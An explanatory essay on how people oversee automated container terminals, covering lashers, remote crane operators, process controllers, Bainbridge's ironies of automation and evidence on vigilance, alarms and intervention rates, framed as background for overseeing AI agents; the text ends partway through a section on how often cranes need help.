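# Human oversight in automated container ports, and what it suggests for AI agents

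## What is automated in a container terminal and what people still do

A container terminal is the part of a port where containers move between ships and trucks, trains or other ships. In an automated terminal, software drives the yard cranes, the vehicles that feed them, or both. The first opened in Rotterdam in 1993, and by 2025 there were about 75. All of them still need people. Dockworkers unfasten the cargo on deck, drivers operate the ship cranes (some now from a desk), mechanics repair the machines, and control-room staff watch the terminal and step in when the software cannot continue.

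Ports therefore have three decades of experience with people overseeing machines that mostly run themselves. People now increasingly oversee AI agents in the same way. These are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by taking actions in software or in the world. How much of the ports' experience applies to AI agents depends on what port workers do, which is easiest to see by following a single container.

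### One container, from ship to truck

Before a crane can lift an import container off a ship at Altenwerder, a Hamburg terminal run by the port company HHLA, lashers have to free it. Lashers are the dockworkers who fit and undo, by hand, the rods and twist locks (corner fittings that fasten one container to the next) that hold the cargo in place at sea. Some of Rotterdam's terminals are among the most automated anywhere. When the port's lashers went on strike in October 2025, container operations there still mostly stopped, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Container Ops Remains at Standstill as Lashers Extend Strike* (2025). The lashers normally handle 17,000 full import containers a day, according to a port spokesperson quoted in Maritime Professional's *Ship Backlog Grows Amidst Lashers' Strike at Rotterdam Port* (2025). Axxess International's *Rotterdam Labor Dispute Causes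 Renewed Port Delays Across Northern Europe* (2025) reported that trucks, trains and barges, which need no lashing, kept moving.

Automated lashing is still in development, according to *Widespread container securing system innovation* (Bylett, 2026). *On the lash* (Davison, 2026) examines mechanical, hydraulic and structural systems that could replace the dangerous work on deck. Meanwhile, some ports have made the manual work safer. *ABP invests in safer container handling* (Strong, 2026) reports that the British operator ABP has installed special stations for handling twist locks at its Humber terminals.

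The ship-to-shore crane is the large quay crane that lifts containers on and off the ship. Altenwerder's original cranes have two trolleys. HHLA's *That's how the CTA works* describes a driver in a glazed cab who runs the main trolley, allows for the ship's movement and sets the container on a platform partway down the crane. An older account, Port Technology's *Altenwerder setting the future pattern with state-of-the-art container terminal*, gives three reasons for keeping that driver: computers could not offset the ship's motion, they could not match a skilled driver's pace, and nobody should hand a computer responsibility for safety where ship and terminal meet. Better technology can remove the first two reasons but cannot settle the third, which is a view about who should answer for an accident.

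Crane drivers are now moving from the cab to remote operation, in which they drive or assist a machine from a desk through cameras and sensors. According to HHLA's *Innovative leap in the Port of Hamburg* (2026), the company planned to bring its first three remote-controlled ship cranes into full operation in February 2026 and to replace all 14 by 2030. About 70 crane drivers had by then trained on a simulator to become remote operators. Three more cranes arrived in April, according to HHLA's *Three additional remote-controlled container gantry cranes for CTA* (2026). The new cranes automate parts of loading and unloading, and HHLA is also retraining the lashers who work on them.

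On the platform of the older cranes, lashers take off the twist locks and the terminal checks the container's number. From there the move is automated. A second trolley lowers the container onto an automated guided vehicle, a driverless carrier that finds its position using 17,000 transponders while a program searches for the quickest route. The vehicle drives itself to a charging station when its battery runs low. Patrick Terminals in Brisbane and Sydney instead uses automated straddle carriers, tall wheeled machines that lift, carry and stack containers on their own. Many terminals still use tractors with drivers.

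Altenwerder's yard has 26 storage blocks, each with two automated stacking cranes. One crane is taller, so the two can pass each other, and either can do the other's work during maintenance. Software picks the slot for each container. People enter the yard to do what the cranes cannot. Refrigerated containers need electricity, so a worker usually plugs them in, checks their temperature and unplugs them before they leave. People also repair machines that break down and handle exceptions, which are situations the software cannot resolve and passes to a person. A few of the port officials and operators interviewed for the US Government Accountability Office's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) said that automated equipment may need repair more often than conventional equipment, and that both repairs and exceptions reduce output.

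The crane then loads the container onto a truck. At some terminals, a remote operator takes over for the last few inches and guides the container onto the trailer, probably because the trailer is the one thing in the sequence that the terminal does not control. It belongs to somebody else, it may be parked slightly crooked, and its driver may be close by.

At the gate, cameras and radio tags identify trucks and containers. GAO describes terminals where the system sends this information to a clerk, who verifies it by hand. At one terminal, clerks who used to deal with nearly 5,000 trucks a day in person now work at a distance from them. The equipment supplier ABB, quoted in *More than a checkpoint* (2026), instead describes gates where routine visits go through automatically and clerks handle only the unusual ones. Under that arrangement, clerks never see mistakes in visits that the software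 classifies as routine.

### Two layers of software

Two kinds of program control these machines. The terminal operating system plans where each container goes and in what order. The equipment control system turns those plans into movements of particular machines. For example, the terminal operating system might plan for a container to go from the quay to a certain block, near the top of the stack because a truck is due for it in the morning. The equipment control system then picks a vehicle, routes it around the others, and brings the stacking crane to the right spot at the right moment.

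The boundary is sharper at some terminals than at others. HHLA wrote its own software for Altenwerder that both handles planning and sends orders to cranes and tractors by mobile data link. Many operators buy planning software instead, and may then have to fit it to machines from several manufacturers. In *Container Terminal Automation*, a survey of the world's automated terminals, Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2022) note that coordinating the equipment is hardest where a terminal combines old and new systems from different suppliers.

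The two layers cause different problems for the people in the control room. After a planning error, every machine may work perfectly and still bury an urgent container under four others. A process controller, who watches the flow of the whole terminal and removes blockages, handles these problems. Errors in the lower layer are more local, such as a vehicle that stops in its lane or a crane that cannot find the corners of a container, and a remote operator or a mechanic deals with them.

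AI in the current sense is entering terminals mainly through the planning layer. HHLA says it will soon use AI to choose storage slots. At an industry conference in 2026, Subbu Bhat of the software firm Tideworks said that 43% of terminals, and 64% of large ones, were prioritising investment in AI. *Market and systems growth* (Davison, 2026) quotes his view that this interest was well ahead of the foundations needed to support it.

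### What "fully automated" means

The common labels "semi-automated" and "fully automated" cover only stacking in the yard and transport between quay and yard. In the definitions that Knatz and colleagues use, a semi-automated terminal has automated stacking, but people drive the vehicles. A fully automated terminal has no drivers on the vehicles or the yard cranes. Neither label depends on whether ship cranes, gates or lashing are automated.

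Other sources define these terms differently. GAO applies them to individual technologies. It calls a crane semi-automated if a person, in the cab or at a desk, guides the container over the final inches, and fully automated if nobody has to. A fully automated terminal can therefore have many semi-automated cranes. PortEconomics' *Automation in container port systems and management* includes remotely operated ship cranes in its definition of a fully automated terminal. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* has a third category, "completely automated", for terminals that add remote-controlled or automated ship cranes to the other automated equipment.

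Sources can therefore appear to disagree about whether fully automated container terminals exist. *Container Port Automation*, published in October 2021 by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found that none existed yet, according to a summary in the trade magazine Hansa. Knatz and colleagues' list, dated January 2022, has 18. The Forum applied a stricter standard and noted that no terminal had completely automated its quay cranes. "Fully automated" is thus usable only in a narrow sense, meaning that nobody sits on the vehicles or the yard cranes during routine operation. Many people may still work elsewhere in the terminal.

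Counts of automated terminals vary by source. The Forum found 53 terminals automated to some degree in 2021 and put their share at about 4%, which Freight News specifies is a share of global container terminal capacity. Knatz and colleagues counted 63 a few months later, but their list includes two Spanish terminals twice, so 61 is more accurate. For 2025, Port Economics, Management and Policy gives 76 out of about 850 terminals of relevant size, or 9.0% of terminals and 14.7% of their land area. A companion page, *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface*, gives 77. A chart by the transport geographer Jean-Paul Rodrigue, *Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2025*, divides 75 of them into 49 semi-automated, 16 fully automated and 10 completely automated.

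The 4% and 9% figures are not directly comparable, since one is a share of capacity and the other a share of terminals. Even the shares of terminals reported at different times are inconsistent. Rodrigue, in *The geography of port terminal automation*, counted 47 automated terminals in mid-2018 and put them at 8.8% of the total, which implies a base of only about 530. The number of automated terminals has clearly grown, but it is harder to say how much their share has grown.

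Automation spread slowly at first. After Rotterdam in 1993, only seven more automated terminals opened before the financial crisis of 2008–9, according to Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2023) in *Container Terminal Automation*, a journal article that followed their survey. One of these was Altenwerder, which Port of Hamburg's *HHLA Container Terminal Altenwerder GmbH* dates to 2002. Its planners decided in 1999 to combine two-trolley ship cranes, guided vehicles and automated stacking cranes, which were all proven but had never been used together, according to HHLA's *CTA history*. Growth picked up in the 2010s as equipment became standard and costs fell. China's first fully automated terminal opened at Xiamen in March 2016, and Qingdao and the fourth phase of Shanghai's Yangshan port followed in 2017. Yangshan's is now the largest single automated terminal in the world, according to the Shanghai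 Municipal Government's *Shanghai Port sets new record in monthly container throughput* (2026). China's transport ministry counted 10 automated container terminals in late 2021 (Xinhua, *China sees largest scale of existing and being-constructed automated container terminals worldwide*, 2021) and 30 as of 2025 (Xinhua, *China home to eight of world's top 10 ports by cargo throughput*, 2026). The ministry may count more generously than Knatz and colleagues, who list only six in China at about the time the ministry counted 10. Whether automated equipment moves more containers than human drivers would is disputed.

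### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers call the control-room work supervisory control. A computer runs a process from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, watches the results and intervenes when something goes wrong. To intervene well, the person needs situation awareness: seeing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. These three levels come from Mica Endsley's model, the most widely used in air traffic management according to *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers*. Distance makes all three harder. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that someone who takes charge of a driverless vehicle remotely is in a significantly different position from a driver inside it. Crane drivers who move to an office face something similar. A few of GAO's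 interviewees said that rain or fog can obscure a crane's camera view when a driver in the cab might still see.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of what can go wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She describes a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" to which nobody may have given much thought. She is most concerned about two of those tasks, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

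The job of watching is harder to justify. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them if it was given the job because it can weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

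Taking over is also difficult because skill fades with disuse. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly, with few actions. After a long period of monitoring, that operator may overshoot and correct, and then be unable to tell a fault in the plant from a misjudged adjustment. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves and their sense of its current state. In manually controlled plants, they used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that sense. Takeovers tend to happen when something unusual is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. On this argument, the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

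Her paper is a few pages long and reports no experiment. A reassessment after 30 years, *The ironies of automation*, found the ironies still present in case studies from three fields. That does not show that they occur in ports, so for container terminals the argument is best treated as a hypothesis. It predicts that control-room staff will miss rare faults that raise no alarm, that remote operators will be slow or clumsy when they take over a machine they seldom drive, and that working by hand will become harder as terminals' experienced drivers retire.

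Bainbridge also describes two conditions under which these problems should be milder, and ports may meet both. The first is that shutting down is simple and inexpensive, so the system can shut itself down and nobody has to take over while it is running. A yard crane, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop where it is. The second is that operators deal with frequent alarms, which gives them practice at controlling the process and thinking about it. A remote operator who places containers on trucks all shift keeps at least that skill in use. The problems should therefore be worst in rare events, and in failures where stopping the machines leaves a yard full of containers that somebody still has to move.

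## Watching the machines from a control room

Process controllers and remote operators can sit a few metres apart in a terminal's control room and do very different work. A process controller follows the flow of the whole terminal and seldom looks at a particular container, while a remote operator watches one crane through cameras, and often just one corner of one container. Both spend part of the day waiting until they have to step in, and this waiting is what worried Bainbridge.

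### The process controller

In TBA Group's *Human Machine Interfaces* (2019), Azadeh Shirzad, a designer at the firm, and Yvo Saanen, its founder, write that a process controller must watch operations closely and deal promptly with every exception. TBA sells software for this job. Shirzad and Saanen think existing software makes the job needlessly hard, because the facts about a single problem are spread across several systems, and neither the terminal operating system nor the equipment control system helps much with exceptions. They say a controller therefore needs "mastermind skills".

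Suppose a ship-to-shore crane is idle. The planning software may show only that the crane's list of moves is running late. The cause could be a vehicle that has stopped in its lane, which appears in another program, or a container that a stacking crane cannot reach because others are on top of it. The controller has to link the delay to its cause before acting. Shirzad and Saanen say that control-room staff also get too much information, most of it irrelevant to their roles, which makes the work stressful and tiring.

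TBA's remedy is a dashboard that puts a warning icon on the picture of a crane whose work is delayed. The controller clicks on the crane, opens the delayed row in its list, and sees which move is stuck and why. If the problem is with an automated vehicle, a notification also describes the problem and its consequences, offers advice, gives the time of the report, and sometimes includes a button that resolves the issue. The controller's options are mostly limited to managing the flow of work, such as choosing which job goes next or which machine takes it, while the remote operator is responsible for driving a crane out of trouble.

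The article is partly an advertisement, because it finds existing screens inadequate and then presents the firm's own. It gives no figures for missed exceptions or for how much the dashboard helps. Its complaint about scattered information is easier to believe, because people who study quite different machines make it too. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising fleets of drones, describes interfaces that split information between camera feeds, data panels and maps, so that operators struggle to keep a coherent view. According to TBA Group, standards for terminal screens are also hard to find, because there are few automated terminals and almost every one works differently.

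### The remote operator

According to ABB's *Remote crane operations*, the crane handles most of its own cycle, so the remote operator mainly supervises and acts only when required. ABB sells the equipment, and operators may be much busier than this at terminals with frequent exceptions.

Karvonen's doctoral thesis, *User Experience Goals in Human-Centred Design of Safety-Critical Systems* (2019), gives a better picture of the desk itself. In one of its projects, the Finnish research centre VTT and the crane maker Konecranes designed a station for operating yard cranes remotely. The prototype had two joysticks, a touch-screen tablet and a 32-inch screen that combined camera views with data from the crane. The researchers tested it on a simulator. The exercises, which give a fair idea of what an operator has to notice, included strong wind, a trailer almost the same colour as the container,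 a truck driver walking about in the loading area, and a locked pin on the trailer. The operator can lift, lower and position the container, and can adjust the cameras to see it better. The software normally decides which container to move.

### What a driver loses and gains by leaving the cabin

A driver in the cabin feels and hears the crane move and sees the load directly, while a remote operator gets only what the sensors capture, the network delivers in time and a screen can show. *Human–Machine Interface for Remote Crane Operation* (Sitompul, 2022) draws this distinction in a review of 21 papers on remote crane controls. Depth is a particular problem because a flat picture makes it harder to judge how far the container is from the trailer. *Evaluating Graphical User Interfaces for Improving Depth Perception with Remote Crane Operators* (Sitompul and Harju, 2024) treats this as a new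 difficulty that came with the move to the control room. Remote operators probably also lose the feel of the wind, and have to judge gusts from a gauge or from how the load swings on the screen.

Research outside ports describes similar losses. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of people who remotely help automated cars through road works, lists delay and the lack of physical sensation and sound among the important human factors. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (2026), Man and Persson visited Nordic ferry operators and interviewed their staff. Specialists in remote pilotage told them that delays beyond about a second may be unacceptable when a ship is manoeuvring under time pressure. During one visit to a remote operation centre, the connection dropped.

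The evidence from cranes comes mostly from small, qualitative studies. For *Enhancing the user experience of the crane operator* (2012), Karvonen and two colleagues, one of them from Konecranes, studied conventional and remote crane work through 12 operator interviews and observations. Remote operation involved more uncertainty, while cabin work placed more emphasis on dynamism, which roughly means keeping up with a situation as it changes. Seeing the yard through cameras could plausibly explain the extra uncertainty, but the study compared the demands of the work and did not count mistakes, so it cannot show whether that uncertainty made anyone drive worse.

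Next, six crane experts tried two layouts in a simulator, one with two camera views and the other with four. With either layout, they could not clearly see a container in the outermost truck lanes without adjusting the cameras, and the overview camera was too blurred when zoomed in to check a truck's number plate. They also found some views hard to understand. The published accounts of this test do not quite agree. An article reprinted in Karvonen's thesis reports no clear preference between the layouts, and partial success in making operators feel safe and present. A later paper, *Evaluation of user experience goal fulfillment*, finds that the prototype supported neither feeling, although it supported a sense of control much better. Sitompul's review, summarising the later paper, adds that operators preferred two views because four were too small on a single monitor. With only six participants,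 these differences should not be given much weight. The station was still under development, and Konecranes later installed a version at Lamong Bay in Indonesia.

Operators who have worked both on the crane and remotely are better placed to compare the two. Sitompul (2022), in *The Impacts of Different Work Locations and Levels of Automation*, interviewed eight of them at an Indonesian terminal. They described good and bad effects from both the move to a control room and the cranes' partial automation. The study is limited to a small group at one terminal, and it recorded their experiences rather than measuring their performance.

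Working at a desk also keeps operators away from the hazards of the quay and spares them from bending over to look down from the cabin. ABB's *Moving crane operations to the control room* argues that cameras mounted on the crane often give a more comprehensive view than the cabin, especially as cranes come to lift above 50 metres. It also expects less fatigue and less strain on the neck and back. With nobody on board, the crane can accelerate harder. Operators sit near each other and near maintenance staff, so they can ask questions across the room that once needed a radio call. One control room in another industry uses a red light to show colleagues that an operator is handling something critical and should be left alone.

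Much of this is ABB's case as a supplier, and its evidence comes largely from process plants rather than ports. But ABB does concede that a common mistake is to move the old monitors and working habits into one big room without asking how the people there need to work together. A new desk can also be awkward to use. When four testers tried an early remote station for a reach stacker, a vehicle that lifts containers with a long arm, they gave it 59 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. *Early stage user experience design* rates that score as marginal and not acceptable.

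Designers can restore some of the missing cues. Sitompul's review describes an experiment in which operators steadied a load faster when they heard a swinging sound that grew louder as the load swayed more. In another, controls that pushed back against the operator's hand had a similar benefit. These experiments had four and five participants, and neither involved a port crane.

### When nobody is there to notice an odd noise

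A driver who spends eight hours in a machine also inspects it, though nobody planned it that way. If the brakes feel soft or a motor sounds wrong, the driver mentions it at the end of the shift. Drivers also correct for a crane that pulls slightly to one side, and may never report it.

Short, planned checks become more important in automated terminals because no drivers report on a machine's condition, according to *Maintenance of automated terminals* (Keskinen, Annala and Miedema, 2017), a paper published by the equipment maker Kalmar. Somebody has to inspect the optical and other sensors regularly by hand, and specialists have to recalibrate them. The crane rails also need measuring, because many terminals stand on reclaimed land that settles over the years, and a shift that a human driver might not notice can make an automated crane inaccurate. In the worst case, one broken machine can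 close part of the terminal for 15 to 30 minutes while staff remove it.

The equipment control system tracks every machine around the clock, and analysts can pick up changes too gradual for a driver to feel. Keskinen and colleagues say that this often allows repairs before a breakdown. The paper also says that automatic diagnostics will not report every fault, so trained people still have to search the data for problems that have raised no alarm. Kalmar sells maintenance contracts, which gives it a reason to stress how much care the machines need, but less reason to disclose that the diagnostics miss some faults.

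The ferry engineers whom Man and Persson interviewed relied on unusual sounds and smells, such as burning insulation, to catch faults before any reading crossed an alarm threshold. These checks have to replace what the engineers could hear and smell. Sensors can do part of that work, but they can also fail. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors.

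Unlike continuous watching, a scheduled inspection does not depend on anyone staying alert for hours. The inspector checks a particular machine at a set time, using a list. This may well catch slow problems, such as worn parts or drifting sensors, better than drivers did in passing. But it does not help when a container starts to slip or a person walks into a loading lane.

### What games show about keeping track of a terminal

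Process controllers and planners need situation awareness of a system too large for anyone to see at once. Most of the experimental work on this in container terminals comes from a group at Delft University of Technology, which built games that imitate terminal planning. In *The Role of Awareness for Complex Planning Task Performance* (Lukosch, Groen and colleagues, 2016), students played a game in which they placed containers in a yard, assigned cranes to ships and lost points when equipment stood idle. Of 142 participants, 107 supplied usable data. The researchers concluded that situation awareness helped considerably with this kind of joint planning. However, the game's clock stopped whenever a player switched to the planning screen, and process controllers can't pause a real terminal while they plan.

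Kurapati (2017) went further with three studies in *Situation Awareness for Socio Technical Systems*. In the largest, 145 students played the same game alone. Those who did better on a separate multitasking test, which used software designed by NASA, tended to score higher as planners. More emotionally stable players also did better. The journal version, *Relating planner task performance* (Kurapati, Lukosch and colleagues, 2017), suggests that terminals might consider such traits when they recruit planners and assign tasks. That seems a large step to take from a game, since the tests may predict who learns a new game quickly as much as who would be good at the job after five years.

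The team studies bear more directly on what a control-room screen should show. Twenty-six students, mostly Dutch, played a version with four roles, including a controller. They performed better when each player sought out the information they needed than when everyone received the same shared information. Kurapati attributes this to time pressure. In a third study, 80 participants played a board game about disruptions. By contrast, these players made their best-informed decisions when they shared everything and talked it through, but this took a long time. The results suggest that a controller with a late ship needs a short list of relevant information, while a team replanning after a serious disruption may do better with shared information and a discussion. They also fit the complaint at TBA that control rooms give everyone too much information.

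All of the Delft participants in these studies were students, and Kurapati acknowledges that the games were simpler than a real terminal. It is hard to say how much that matters, but one experiment in Sitompul's review gives reason for caution. Researchers added a recommended lifting path and collision warnings to the video from a tower crane. Five professional operators finished faster with the extra information, whereas 30 non-operators finished faster without it. So a display that slows students down may help professional operators, and perhaps the reverse is also true.

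### Is watching the weak point?

Bainbridge based her case against having people watch machines on laboratory measurements of vigilance loss, but much of what people say about control rooms today is the opinion of those who work in them or study them.

Man and Persson provide the richest recent evidence of this kind. They work for ABB and drew on 44 maritime professionals, 27 from navigation and 17 from engineering or technical roles. Many named boredom, wandering attention and loss of touch with the process as risks of monitoring ferries that shuttle along the same short route all day. They also worried that an operator might carry an assumption over from one vessel to another. These concerns are informed, and some participants had seen automation go wrong, but the study did not measure whether people took longer to spot a fault in the sixth hour of watching than in the first. Parts of the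 study are also predictions, because it concerns a future in which one small team ashore supervises several ferries.

A direct complaint about human monitoring in a port comes from Qingdao, and it concerns cranes that move bulk cargo with a bucket, not containers. If the bucket swings too far on its rope, it can hit something or someone. In *A Geometric Model with Stochastic Error for Abnormal Motion Detection*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2024) say that the swing is usually measured and monitored by "subjective eyeball inspection", which they call inaccurate and unreliable. They may well be right, since judging an angle by eye is hard even for an alert person, but they give no figure for how many dangerous swings people miss. Their own system locates the bucket in images from a single camera and calculates the angle from its position and the length of the rope, taking about a hundredth of a second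 per image. The test shows that software can measure the swing, but the main recording lasts less than seven minutes, so it doesn't show how the system would perform over months of bad weather and dirty lenses.

Using ports as their example, Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* that AI could overload operators and leave them unaware of its decisions. This position paper uses invented scenarios and reports no measurements.

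It is also unclear whether boredom is the main danger. Shirzad and Saanen describe process controllers who have too much to look at. Man and Persson found one remote operation centre with up to 13 screens at a single workstation, and engineers on a hybrid ferry told them that a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. An operator may be bored for most of a shift and overwhelmed for ten minutes of it, and changes that help with one problem can worsen the other. For example, more alarms might rouse an operator during quiet periods but would add to the overload during busy ones.

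There is some experimental evidence that better displays and alerts can fix much of this. Sitompul's review includes a test in which 20 people, none of them crane operators, monitored a tower crane and had to respond to unsafe situations. Half used an ordinary dashboard, while the other half saw a virtual copy of the crane overlaid on the room around them. The group with the virtual crane responded faster and made fewer errors. Of these experiments, this is probably the closest to what a crane supervisor does, although it involved a construction crane rather than a port crane.

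Signalling hazards by touch may also help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), Wang, Xing and colleagues at Cranfield University had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car or drone as up to three others closed in on it. Sometimes they wore a vest that signalled each hazard in a code they had practised. The position of the vibration on their back showed the hazard's direction. For drones, a vibration on the upper chest meant the hazard was above, and one on the abdomen meant it was below. The table gives participants' average ratings of their own awareness, where higher is better.

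| What participants had | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Vest only, screens off | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 |

The vest raised awareness without a reliable change in workload, and the gain from adding it to the screens was large by the usual statistical conventions. Participants felt more aware with the vest alone than with the screens alone, probably because the simulation had the exact location of each hazard and passed it on through the vest. In a real yard, the vest's usefulness would depend on the accuracy of its sensors. The ratings may also reflect confidence more than knowledge, a weakness of the questionnaire that Wang and colleagues mention. The experiment did not test vigilance either. Participants watched one vehicle at a time for about ten seconds before a sound announced that the hazard had begun, so they never had to notice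 one unprompted after a long, uneventful period.

Too many alarms call for a different remedy, which is to remove the ones that do not matter. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of operator support in a simulated chemical plant, again not a port. They divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23. The first group had a plain alarm system, the second had one that filtered out non-critical alarms, the third had the filter plus on-screen instructions, and the fourth had both plus advice from an AI system. Each group had one more aid than the one before, so the design can separate the value of each addition. In one of the three emergencies, participants faced a flood of alarms and had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

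An alert can only cover a fault that somebody foresaw and fitted a sensor for. Kalmar's own account of undetected maintenance problems suggests that terminals have faults that no alert covers. Better screens make the machines easier to watch, but someone still has to watch them, and someone also has to check that the alerts still work.

Terminals could find out how serious the remaining weakness is in ports. Amazu and colleagues tried to predict, without eye trackers or electrode caps, whether an operator would handle an alarm correctly. They used records that a control room can collect anyway, such as how quickly people reacted, which screens they opened and which alarms they silenced, and found that some of these helped predict the outcome. Automated terminals already log their machines continuously. By matching those logs with what controllers clicked and when, a terminal could measure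 how long its staff take to notice a stopped vehicle, and whether they take longer at the end of a shift than at the start.

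## What happens when a machine asks for help

When a yard crane cannot finish a move, its software stops it and sends a request to the control room, so operators seldom have to spot a stopped crane themselves. An operator then runs the crane remotely until it can continue on its own. This lets one person look after many machines. The number depends mostly on how often requests come in and how long each one takes.

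### From the stop to the restart

The *Construction Guideline of Automated Container Terminal* (2021), a draft standard from China's Ministry of Transport with case studies from working terminals, describes automated yard cranes in Oman that measure a truck's position with laser scanners. Lights direct the driver forwards or back. If a street truck collecting a container is parked half a metre too far forward and doesn't move, the crane cannot continue.

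A move can also fail because the frame that grips the container doesn't lock onto its corners, or because the number on the container doesn't match the work order, in which case the guideline calls for an alarm or a human decision. At a terminal in Tianjin, a crane also requests an operator when a truck has not arrived within the estimated time, according to Henriksson, Lin and Wang in *Increasing terminal capacity by 10%*.

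The software can handle some failures itself. After stacking a container, the cranes in Oman check its position with lasers and try again if it is out of line. (The guideline allows an offset of 35 millimetres from the container below.) The crane may already have tried twice by the time a request reaches a person.

The crane then waits, sometimes with a container hanging from it. That is usually safe, but the truck driver has to wait too, and where two cranes share a pair of rails, the stopped one can block the other. The request joins a queue. In the yard, the guideline says any desk should be able to connect to any crane, so the request can go to the next free operator.

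That operator probably wasn't watching this crane. Bainbridge's plant operators could get a feel for the process before their shift, whereas a remote operator has a few seconds to find out which crane has stopped, what task it was doing, whether it is holding a container and, above all, whether anyone is in the lane. Mawan, a terminal in Shenzhen, put 20 cameras on each of its 36 converted yard cranes. Its operators see at most eight pictures at a time, and the display changes with the task. This saves them from searching, but software then determines what they look at first.

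The operator may only need to ask the truck driver over the intercom to back up. Otherwise, the operator uses joysticks to line up the load, corrects the number or cancels the job. If remote control doesn't work either, the guideline allows people to enter the area and repair the crane or fix the problem by hand. That takes longer, because the automated area is behind a fence and the machines may not restart until the people inside confirm that it is safe.

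Handing the crane back to automatic control also needs care. If the operator sets a container down one slot away from where it should go and nobody updates the terminal operating system, the next crane sent to fetch it will find the wrong container or none, and someone will have to handle a new exception.

### What delay and poor pictures do

A remote operator sees the camera video after a short delay. According to Konecranes' *Validating private 5G for remote and automated yard crane operations*, the industry standard is a delay of no more than about 200 milliseconds. The Chinese guideline allows up to 250 milliseconds. It also gives a top speed of 4.5 metres a second for stacking cranes at Qingdao, and at that speed another 100 milliseconds of delay adds 45 centimetres to the stopping distance. An operator lowering a container onto a trailer moves much more slowly, so the delay probably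 slows the work more than it reduces safety, since the operator has to nudge the load and wait to see the result.

Missing data can be worse than late data. Lost video packets distort the picture, but lost control signals make the crane slow down or stop, and an emergency stop is hard on its brakes. In 2025 Konecranes and the network supplier Nokia tested a private 5G network on six cranes at a working European terminal for about two months. The average delay on the data link was 24 milliseconds, slightly above the target of 20, and operators found the cranes responsive. Konecranes reports network availability of 100% and measured packet loss of 0.00%, but one crane stopped eight times when its connection passed from one radio cell to another. About one stop a week adds little work, but it shows that a high availability figure doesn't rule out interruptions.

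### Why the yard and the quay differ

ABB says one operator can supervise around 25 automated stacking cranes but usually only one ship-to-shore crane. An ABB sales manager interviewed by Hughes in *Off the dock* said "up to 25", so 25 is best read as a maximum.

If each crane makes 20 moves an hour, an operator with the maximum of 25 cranes oversees 500 moves an hour and has an average of 7.2 seconds for each. That is possible only if very few moves need attention. Henriksson argues in *Next level remote operations* that the yard job has become supervision because the newer cranes can pick containers up from street trucks, and set them down, without help.

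In many yards, people still do some of the routine work. In Tianjin each operator supervises six cranes, each making about 30 moves an hour, which leaves the operator about 20 seconds per move. The operator needs that time. Software handles moves within the stack and onto the terminal's own trucks, but according to China's Ministry of Transport, a person still guides every container on or off a street truck once it is below a safe height. At Mawan each operator supervises at least three cranes. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals* gives three to four per operator for rubber-tyred yard cranes. These ratios mostly reflect how much routine work a terminal leaves to people, though some also reflect what unions and employers have agreed.

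On the ship cranes in the fourth phase of Yangshan, the main trolley travels automatically above a safe height, but a remote operator handles the pick-up and set-down of every container below that height. In the terminal's yard, operators only monitor safety and deal with exceptions. Houting, Nikkila and Wagenaar, in *Use of Digital Twins to Smooth the Implementation of STS Crane Automation*, give two reasons why parts of the quay cycle remain manual: people may be in the work area, and work below deck is technically hard to automate. The ship also moves, unlike a yard block.

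Waiting also causes more disruption at the quay. An operator who was needed for only a third of each cycle could in theory serve two ship cranes, but whenever both needed help at once, one would stand still and the ship might leave late. The idle crane would soon hold up its automated guided vehicles as well, and the Chinese guideline recommends four or five of these per ship crane.

One way to keep a crane from stopping for every problem is to have someone other than its operator handle the exceptions. In the arrangement Henriksson describes, the crane still has its own operator, who skips any container they cannot unload and carries on. A remote checker, who verifies containers from the office, then sorts out the problem.

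The ratio of operators to quay cranes may be about to change. One operator at Qingdao now controls two cranes, according to *Qingdao Port Almost Runs Itself* (Sun and Song, 2025), but those cranes unload iron ore, which has no twist locks to undo or corners to line up. A China Daily report (2025) is more relevant to containers. The newspaper says an automated ship crane at Qingdao can now cope with a ship that has shifted position, and pass through a 40-centimetre gap at 15 kilometres an hour without human intervention. ABB has also launched a system that lets a small group of operators share several ship cranes, according to Industry Asia Pacific's *Quay Crane Automation Targets Port Efficiency Gains*. That report is based on ABB's announcement and includes no results from a terminal.

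### How often cranes need help

Terminals rarely publish intervention rates, even though a staffing ratio means little without one. McKinsey lists difficulty in handling exceptions among the very significant operational challenges of automated ports, but a terminal can't work out from that how many operators to hire.

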